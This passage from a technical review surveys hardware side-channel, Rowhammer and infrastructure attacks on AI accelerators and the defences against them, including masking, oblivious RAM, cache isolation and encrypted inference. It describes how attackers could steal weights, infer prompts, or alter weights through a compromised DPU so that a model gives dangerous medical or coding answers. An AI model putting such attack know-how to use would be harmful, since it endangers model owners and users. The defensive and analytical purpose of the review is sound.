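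The function after the layer is harder to compute on shares because it replaces negative values with zero, and so depends on the sign. With 8 bits, the values from 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers, so 251 means −5. Shares of 200 and 61 make 5, while shares of 200 and 51 make −5, and neither share alone reveals the sign. The chip can't add the shares to find the sign, because that would recreate the secret number. Instead it converts them into *Boolean shares*, which combine by XOR, so each bit of the number is 1 if the two shares differ in that bit. The sign then depends only on the top bits of the shares, and the chip can apply the function while the number stays split.

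This conversion takes extra time and random bits because the chip has to work out every carry in the hidden addition. Carries need AND gates. A chip can compute the XOR of two split bits one share at a time, but for AND it has to mix the shares, adding fresh random bits so that the mixture reveals nothing. The one-bit adder in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), which is made of such gates, takes five clock cycles.

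*MaskedNet* (2019), the first accelerator design to use masking against power analysis, had another problem with signs. Neural networks normally use arithmetic that doesn't wrap around. If a chip masks 5 by subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 without wrapping, the result is negative for 250 of the 256 possible random numbers. If it masks 200 the same way, the result is negative for only 55. The sign of the share therefore leaks information about the original value, and MaskedNet needed circuits that draw the same power for either sign. *BoMaNet* (2020) avoided the problem by using Boolean shares throughout. It took only 3.5% longer to run than an unprotected design but used 5.9 times the chip area. Both designs ran networks with single-bit weights, which need no multipliers.

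Masking adds more overhead when a network uses ordinary weights. Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator that splits data into three Boolean shares. Masking its normal multiply-and-add circuits this way multiplied its energy use by 37.9. Restricting the weights to powers of two reduced that factor to 5.5, with 64% more area. Multiplying by 4, for example, only shifts the bits two places to the left, which the chip can do to each share separately. The restriction hardly affected accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. Language models may lose more accuracy, since a weight of 0.7 would have to become either 0.5 or 1.

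### Random orders and random weights

*Shuffling* leaves the numbers whole but multiplies them in a random order. If a circuit does 64 multiplications one after another, the weight that the attacker wants is in use at any given moment in only one trace out of 64. The correlation falls to 1/64 of its former value, so the attacker needs 64², or about 4,100, times as many traces as without shuffling. But the attacker can add up all 64 measurements within each trace. The sum always includes the weight's contribution, mixed with 63 others, so by the 1/√N rule from earlier the attacker needs only about 64 times as many traces as without shuffling.

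Shuffling 64 multiplications into a completely random order takes about 296 random bits, and shuffling 4,096 takes about 43,000. Masking an 8-bit activation with two shares takes 8 random bits, plus more for each conversion. The random bit generator must not leak either, so the three-share design also masks the cipher that produces its random bits. An attacker who learns the order can undo the shuffle, so *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) adapts a standard shuffling algorithm to resist side channels. Shuffling also doesn't hide timing, and according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), an attacker can still identify the activation function by how long it takes.

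These defences mostly require new hardware. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, looked for a defence that would work on Google's existing Edge TPU. They trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but much the same function, and picked one at random for each run. The chip has no instruction for choosing between versions of a convolutional layer, so it computes all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Protecting just the first two layers of EfficientNet with three versions made the network take 3.17 times as long to run.

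The t-score used to judge the defence compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. In a small digit classifier, two versions lowered the second layer's score from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so detecting the leak would take about ten times as many traces. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because that layer leaks the input itself.

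With eight very different versions, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, but that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. The same leak would score about 2.2 times as high with 100,000 traces, and the attack on the Jetson Nano used up to 20 million. The defence probably slows an attack without preventing it. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks another family of low-overhead defences, which rely on approximate computation.

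### Hiding memory traffic

*TENNOR* (2026) calls a computation *oblivious* if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. A network with a fixed schedule is already oblivious to the user's data, though its accesses still give away its architecture. *Oblivious RAM* can make any program's choice of addresses oblivious. One common type stores blocks of data in a tree:

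1. Each block belongs to a random leaf, and may sit anywhere on the path from the root to that leaf.
2. To read a block, the chip reads everything on its path.
3. The chip then assigns the block to a new random leaf, encrypts everything again and writes the path back.

An observer sees only random paths, so reading the same block twice looks like reading two different ones. *O2N2* (2026) formally guarantees that the access patterns for any two inputs are statistically indistinguishable. The number of accesses stays visible, so the chip also needs padding to hide a layer's size.

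This protection would make reading a large model's weights about 170 times as slow. Storing 8 billion one-byte weights in 4-kilobyte blocks takes about 2 million blocks, or a tree of about 21 levels. If each node holds four blocks, the chip reads 84 blocks and writes 84 for every block it needs. The TPU v5e described earlier, which can read such a model in 10 milliseconds, would need about 1.7 seconds. *Obelix* (2025), a general system for hiding a program's behaviour on a CPU, made a small matrix multiplication 660 to 720 times as slow. The unprotected multiplication took only 0.053 microseconds, so fixed overheads may explain much of the slowdown.

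Lee and colleagues also describe lower-overhead defences that only confuse the attacker. A chip can mix the accesses of neighbouring layers, split one layer into several, keep some results on the chip or add dummy requests. In the earlier example, the attacker inferred a layer with 64 output channels from 36,864 bytes of weights. If the chip split that layer into two of 18,432 bytes each, the attacker would infer two layers with 32 output channels each.

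In experiments, misled attackers rebuilt networks that performed worse than the originals. Nobody has proved that the defence holds against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might undo it by, for instance, checking whether merging neighbouring layers gives a familiar design. Transformers should make this check easier because they follow few designs. If the victim runs a public model, the defence would have to make it look like a different public model.

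### Doing the work that the model would skip

Constant-time execution removes a timing leak by making every input take as long as the slowest. On microcontrollers, activation functions can vary in how long they take. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) selects results without branches and replaces complicated functions with fixed-length approximations. The change is small, and activation functions are a small part of the computation. A model designed to skip work, however, would lose whatever the skipping saved if it had to run in constant time.

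If a mixture of experts uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, running all of them to hide which ones it uses takes 16 times the expert computation. When a chip generates text for one user, this part of the model would also take about 16 times as long, because the chip would have to read 16 times as many weights. In a batch of 256 users, only the number of tokens per expert leaks. Hiding that completely would also take 16 times the arithmetic, because every expert would have to process 256 tokens instead of an average of 16.

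*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured the trade-off between leakage and padding in a genomic model that routes each token to 2 of 8 experts. Using the number of tokens sent to each expert, a classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a DNA sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding every expert in a layer to the load of the busiest one reduced the accuracy to 8.9% but required 1.38 times as many slots. Full padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times as many.

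These overheads would be higher in a model with more experts. Even here, full padding should require 8/2 = 4 times as much computation, and the measured figure is lower only because the unpadded system already rounded each load up to a multiple of 256 tokens. The compromise also fails when a model generates text for a single user, because the busiest expert then has one token and padding the others to match means running all of them.

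Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding noise to the router's choices or regularly renumbering the experts. Noise could make the model's answers worse, and they left measuring the drawbacks to future work.

### Separate caches and disguised packets

Giving each customer a separate KV cache requires no new hardware, and the design in *Governing the KV Cache* adds only one hash per request. Most of the slowdown comes from customers no longer sharing cached work. Besides the 45% longer wait mentioned earlier, Yan and Zhang found that smaller models under heavy load took several times as long to produce a first token. With their defence, which delays suspicious replies instead, the system served up to 1.6 times as many requests as it did with isolation.

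Another system, SafeKV, isolates only the text it classifies as sensitive. According to Abu Bakar, this cut the extra wait for the first token from 50.41% to 11.74% on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. But any sensitive text the classifier misses has no protection. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that major providers separate caches by organisation, workspace or account, so colleagues may still be able to detect each other's prompts.

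Disguising encrypted packets adds little overhead but protects less. McDonald and Bar Or scored their topic classifier on a scale where 100% means it finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8% for one model, and random padding lowered it from 97.5% to 92.9% for another. Sending packets at a constant rate would hide the timing, but users would wait longer for their text.

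### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on numbers it can't read. A toy version, counting modulo 1,000, shows how this is possible:

1. The client wants to multiply 5 by the server's weight, 3. The client has a secret key, 37, and picks a random public number, 211.
2. It calculates 211 × 37 = 7,807, which is 807 modulo 1,000, and adds 5. It sends the server 211 and 812.
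3. The server multiplies both by 3 and returns 633 and 436 (modulo 1,000).
4. The client calculates 633 × 37, which is 421 modulo 1,000, and subtracts it from 436. The answer is 15.

Real schemes use thousands of numbers in place of 211 and 37. They also add a small random error, because without it an attacker could solve for the key. The error grows with every operation, so the server has to refresh the encrypted data after a limited number of multiplications. This slow step, called *bootstrapping*, can take up to 95% of an encrypted neural network's running time, according to Lee and colleagues.

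The schemes used for neural networks mainly offer addition and multiplication. A transformer also needs exponentials and divisions, such as those that turn attention scores into proportions that add up to 1. Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), replaces these functions with polynomials that are accurate only within a chosen range. Under the bound they give, doubling the polynomial's degree is enough to keep the same accuracy over twice the range. To keep the range small, they use the kind of rotation described earlier to spread out very large activations. They estimate the ranges from sample texts, so an unusual prompt could still produce values outside them.

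Encrypted inference has become much faster. On one A100 GPU, an earlier system needed 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 24.6 seconds. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) addresses text generated one token at a time, which leaves most of an encrypted block empty because the block can hold 32,768 numbers and Llama 3 8B uses only 4,096 for each token. *Cachemir* fills the empty space with copies, which avoids some of the slow steps that move numbers around inside a block.

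| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.94 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, generating one token | GPU | Under 100 seconds |

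Without encryption, a TPU v5e could process 128 tokens with a model of this size in about 10 milliseconds. The 94.5 seconds is more than 9,000 times as long, even on a more powerful chip. At 100 seconds per token, an answer of 260 tokens would take about seven hours.

In return, an attacker with a probe, an antenna or a copy of the server's memory learns nothing useful about the prompt. But because the server can't see the data, it also can't skip work based on it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the server has to run every expert unless the client does the routing.

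The encryption doesn't protect integrity. If the server in the toy example returned 437 instead of 436, the client would calculate 16 and couldn't detect the error. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they don't try to protect its weights, which are stored unencrypted. An attacker could still try to recover the weights with a probe or corrupt them with Rowhammer. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) warns that the encryption software can itself leak information through timing and power.

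Yang and Liu avoid most of the overhead by encrypting less. In their system the client runs the attention steps, the router and the activation functions, and sends only the experts' matrix multiplications to the servers. The experts hold 95.8% of the model's weights, and their multiplications need neither polynomials nor bootstrapping. A passage of 1,024 tokens took 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without protection.

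But the client needs its own GPU and has to exchange data with the servers twice per layer. The lowest reported traffic is 4.59 megabytes per token, or 4.7 gigabytes for the whole passage, which would take about 38 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second. The design suits machines linked within a data centre better than a phone, and it doesn't yet generate text token by token.

### Do results from small chips carry over to large models?

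Most measurements of masking's overhead come from small networks on FPGAs, and Lee and colleagues warn against assuming that this overhead scales directly to large floating-point designs.

Floating-point numbers are hard to mask. To add 1.5 × 2³ and 1.25 × 2⁰, a chip must first shift the smaller number by three places. The size of the shift depends on both secret exponents, so the chip can't process the shares separately. A masked floating-point layer with 4,096 inputs might therefore need a computationally intensive step at each of its 4,096 additions per output, instead of one at the end. Leaving the numbers unmasked is unsafe, since *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a 32-bit floating-point weight from power measurements.

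Quantised models are more promising, because their integer sums can wrap around as masking requires. Conversions should take up a smaller share of the work in a wide model, because a layer with 4,096 inputs needs one conversion per 4,096 multiplications, while the first layer of a typical digit classifier needs one per 784. Attention is less favourable, because a head that works with 128 numbers per token needs an exponential for about every 256 multiplications.

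Masking might also slow text generation less than its energy use suggests. Splitting the activations but not the weights into two shares doubles the arithmetic, as doubling the batch would. A TPU v5e spends part of its time waiting for weights to load even with a batch of 200 inputs, so it could mask a batch of 100 without slowing its matrix multiplications. The arithmetic would still use twice the energy, and a KV cache stored as shares would take twice as long to read.

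Brosch and colleagues argue that highly parallel chips don't need masking if every unit works on the same input, but this wouldn't protect against attacks with a small enough probe or the Kraken attack on tensor cores. Designers of language-model chips have few measurements to guide them. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* proposes masking, balanced circuits and added noise for transformer accelerators, but describes their hardware and performance overhead only with a rating of "medium".

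## How serious are these attacks outside the laboratory, and who can fix them?

No confirmed attack of this kind on an accelerator outside a laboratory appears to be public. Attackers who break into AI services have used exposed software and stolen keys, which is usually easier than measuring a chip or flipping its bits. However, victims could easily miss a successful hardware attack, and some vulnerable chips will stay in use for years.

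### What attackers have done so far

In case studies from Microsoft (2026), intruders attacked AI systems through their software. They probably entered one system through an exposed copy of Kestra, a program that runs automated tasks. They then looked for passwords and keys, collected data and used the victim's computing power to make money. In another case, intruders took over LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to outside AI models. Such a gateway can hold the keys to every model the company pays for.

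The known case closest to the hardware involves the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer inside a server that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on BMCs with firmware from the company AMI. Three months later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it was the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing does not show whether any of the victims' servers ran AI.

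More flaws of this kind probably exist. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 flaws in data-centre BMC firmware and wrote working attacks for nine.

In 2025, China accused NVIDIA of building backdoors into its chips. The accusation is unproven, but if true, it would be a hardware trojan on a huge scale. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* noted that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical.

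The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. An antenna near a GPU leaves no trace in the server's logs, an altered weight may cause errors that look like the model's ordinary mistakes, and a crash caused by Rowhammer looks like one caused by failing memory. The first Rowhammer attack on a GPU is also recent, so criminals have had little time to adopt the method.

### Why steal weights the hard way?

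Most of the published attacks require physical access, a program on the victim's machine or a copy of the model. An attacker who has one of these can often use an easier attack.

The gap is widest for stealing weights. Horvath and colleagues' attack on an edge GPU took up to six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate, one machine would need about 91,000 years to recover a model with 8 billion weights, even if the attack worked equally well on every layer. An intruder with a stolen password could copy the same model over a gigabit connection in about a minute, assuming one byte per weight.

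Physical attacks on servers have similar limits. DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, feeds old encrypted data back into confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker must already control the server and must also fit a device between its processor and memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

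Software is often easier to attack than hardware. A flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that reports on the condition of GPUs, let anyone who could reach it over the network crash the monitoring without logging in. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers used a flaw in another NVIDIA program, NemoClaw, to reach a model on a user's computer and permanently change its behaviour. The result was similar to that of a bit-flip attack but did not require a weak memory cell.

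Even the more alarming assessments partly support the sceptics. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that concluded neither data centres nor AI companies could stop a government from stealing model weights. But the article also describes companies struggling with basic security, and a spy agency that can exploit those weaknesses has little reason to measure a chip's power use.

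### Why the hardware may still matter

Those who hold the opposing view point to how quickly the attacks have improved. Within a year, the number of bits Rowhammer attacks could flip on an RTX A6000 in a few days rose from eight to about 57,000. Attackers have also built a working memory probe against confidential computing for less than $1,000. A risk estimate based on the first demonstration of an attack can therefore become outdated within a year.

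The targets are also valuable enough to justify an expensive attack. Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training one, and a government might pay a great deal to influence the answers that another government's analysts receive. The analysts would have no direct way to notice, because they see only the answers.

Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, argues that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chip it runs on. She also lists counterfeit chips in the supply chain as a risk. She claims that no software patch can fix GPU bit flips. This is true of the memory cells, but she leaves out the settings and driver changes that can stop many attacks from exploiting the flips.

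Attackers can also combine software and hardware attacks. For example, an attacker might use a software bug to run a program on a GPU, which provides the access needed to take over the whole server with Rowhammer. A hardware weakness can therefore make a minor break-in serious, though fixing the software first is still sensible.

The case for doubting that these attacks are serious outside the laboratory is strongest for theft of large models, because no published side-channel attack comes close to extracting one. It is weaker for sabotage, because a Rowhammer attack needs only an ordinary program running on a vulnerable card, and weakest for users' privacy, because some attacks on shared caches need only a customer account.

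### Eclypsium's altered weights

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker could change a model's answers by altering its weights in memory, as CNN first reported in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the researchers made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. According to 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the attack took less than a minute and users would not notice it.

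The attacker must first control the server's BMC or its *data processing unit* (DPU), a card that handles network and storage traffic. Certain protections must also be off, as Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains. With a DPU, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker takes over the DPU. In a separate talk, Lyakhov and Michael, in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, showed that this was possible on NVIDIA's BlueField-3. They bypassed the check that should let the card start only approved software.
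2. The server checks that the model's file is genuine and loads the weights into memory.
3. The DPU can copy data to and from the server's memory without involving the main processor, which is called *direct memory access*. The attacker uses this to overwrite some of the weights.
4. The model answers with the altered weights. The file on the disk is still intact, so checking it again finds nothing.

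Eclypsium's report calls this an "integrity gap" between the model the operator checked and the one that produces the answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Recalculating a checksum of the weights in memory could close the gap. But an attacker who can change the program's code as well as its data could also disable that check, unless the check ran somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

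Unlike Rowhammer or a hardware trojan, this attack abuses a normal route into memory, while the memory cells and the accelerator's arithmetic work correctly. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. He also quotes an example from the report in which a small change makes a model more likely to choose unsafe software components when it writes code. Such a change could do more harm than a crash, because the unsafe code might spread to other systems before anyone noticed.

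NVIDIA answered that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this path. Eclypsium also describes the attack as requiring those protections to be off, so the two companies disagree mostly about how often operators leave them off.

The IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to memory, is probably a relevant protection. Schneier on Security notes that it is off by default in the BIOS, a server's startup settings. Cloud providers normally have to turn it on to assign GPUs safely to virtual machines, so companies that run their own servers without virtual machines may be more exposed. A confidential virtual machine should also block the attack path because it cryptographically isolates its data from the host environment, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

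Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium sells a system that monitors GPUs, BMCs and other hardware in AI data centres and compares their firmware with a database of over 30 million known files. It joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA sells the hardware and has announced a new security platform of its own.

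The best independent support for the findings comes from two hardware security experts who reviewed them at CNN's request and considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their view is good evidence that the attack works under the stated conditions, but it isn't evidence of how many servers meet those conditions.

### Which deployments meet the conditions?

The same attack can be realistic for a camera and almost irrelevant to a data centre. The table compares three common situations:

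| Attack | Edge device | Shared cloud GPU | Data centre with one customer per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power probes and physical glitches | Yes, the attacker can buy the device | Mostly limited to staff | Mostly limited to staff |
| Rowhammer | Only if the attacker can run programs on it | Yes, on some cards with GDDR6 | Only after a break-in, and not yet demonstrated on HBM |
| Watching which neurons or experts a model uses | Possible with malware | Needs a dishonest host or shared memory | Needs a dishonest host |
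| Guessing other users' prompts from a shared cache | Rarely, as most devices have one user | Yes, if the service shares its cache | Yes, if the service shares its cache |
| Altering weights through a DPU or BMC | Rarely, as most devices have neither | Only if protections are off | Only if protections are off |
| Hardware trojan | Needs a dishonest supplier | Needs a dishonest supplier | Needs a dishonest supplier |

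iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* warns that cloud customers who share a GPU may have data in the same memory bank, which is one of the conditions for a Rowhammer attack. A company can avoid this by renting the whole machine, but the users of a chatbot on that machine may still share a cache with each other.

Edge devices are rarely shared, but extracting the small model in a camera is much more practical than extracting a language model. An attacker can then use the stolen weights to plan attacks on every other camera that runs the same model.

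### Why repair is slow

NVIDIA could fix the NemoClaw flaw with a software update, but no update can repair the memory cells that Rowhammer exploits. Replacing a damaged card under warranty doesn't help either if the new card has the same kind of memory.

Owners can sometimes avoid a weakness by changing a setting, but attackers may find a way around the new setting. NVIDIA had been recommending error correction for a year when GPUThor defeated it (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*).

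A new chip takes time to design and then stays in service for years. Jouppi and colleagues designed, built and deployed Google's first TPU in a fast 15 months. In 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, began assuming in its accounts that its servers last six years instead of four. A chip with that development time and working life would still be running more than seven years after its design began.

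Models change much faster than the chips that run them. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 nine months later. GPUThor attacked cards from a 2020 generation, two years older than ChatGPT, that providers still rented out in 2026. Their designers could not have tested them with the language models that customers now run on them. A defence built into the chip has to work for models that don't exist yet, while a software defence can be updated when the model changes.

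Fixes can also slow down hardware that buyers have already paid for. If error correction slowed a fleet of 10,000 A6000s by 5%, which is within the measured range, the owner would need about 530 more cards to do the same work. The owner sees this cost immediately but doesn't see the attacks it prevents, which would often have affected someone else's data. Providers therefore have a reason to leave protections off unless customers or regulators ask for them.

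### Who sets the requirements?

Chip makers and cloud providers bear much of the responsibility. A chip maker decides whether a GPU has features such as encrypted memory, and a provider decides whether to turn them on. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running a model without revealing its weights to the host. The design adds a small, restricted operating system to the confidential processors and GPUs described earlier.

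Egan writes in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that hardware vendors and cloud providers are developing such protocols with limited input from other security experts. She says outsiders could help with device memory, the links between accelerators and key management. NVIDIA's protection also differs most between GPU models in the first two areas.

Standards bodies can make different companies' protections work together. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, customers now want continuous attestation, which is remote proof that a machine is genuine and behaving correctly. This requires devices from different manufacturers to sign their reports in a standard format. Attestation could expose altered DPU firmware if it covered the DPU. It might not reveal altered weights, because it usually covers firmware and settings, not everything in memory.

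The best-known guidance on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with about $1,000, level 3 criminal groups and insiders with up to $1 million, and level 5 the most capable governments, with up to $1 billion. The report's recommendations include confidential computing and, for level 5, developing hardware that answers requests but never releases the weights.

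These levels fit hardware attacks imperfectly, partly because an attacker's access often matters more than their money. A $1,000 memory probe is within an amateur's budget, but few amateurs can get into a data centre and take control of a server. The levels also concern the theft of model weights, so they offer little help to a company that publishes its weights but wants to protect its users' prompts or prevent sabotage.

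Later guidance has mostly built on RAND's security levels or extended existing rules for computers. Google DeepMind used the levels to express the security requirements in its 2025 safety framework. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-234, which adapts 60 existing security controls to the large computing systems that run AI. Guidance from the G7 countries lists what suppliers should disclose about an AI system's components, including its infrastructure. Cyber Security News describes both documents. An inventory of these components can help a buyer find which servers contain a vulnerable card or BMC, but the owner still has to repair or replace the part.

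Governments can also set security requirements for the accelerators they buy. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, which also advertises the company's product, reports that a White House executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US defence department, the NSA and CISA to prioritise defending national security systems that host advanced AI. A government that buys many accelerators could require memory encryption or better Rowhammer protection in its contracts, and manufacturers might then include these features in the chips they sell to everyone else.
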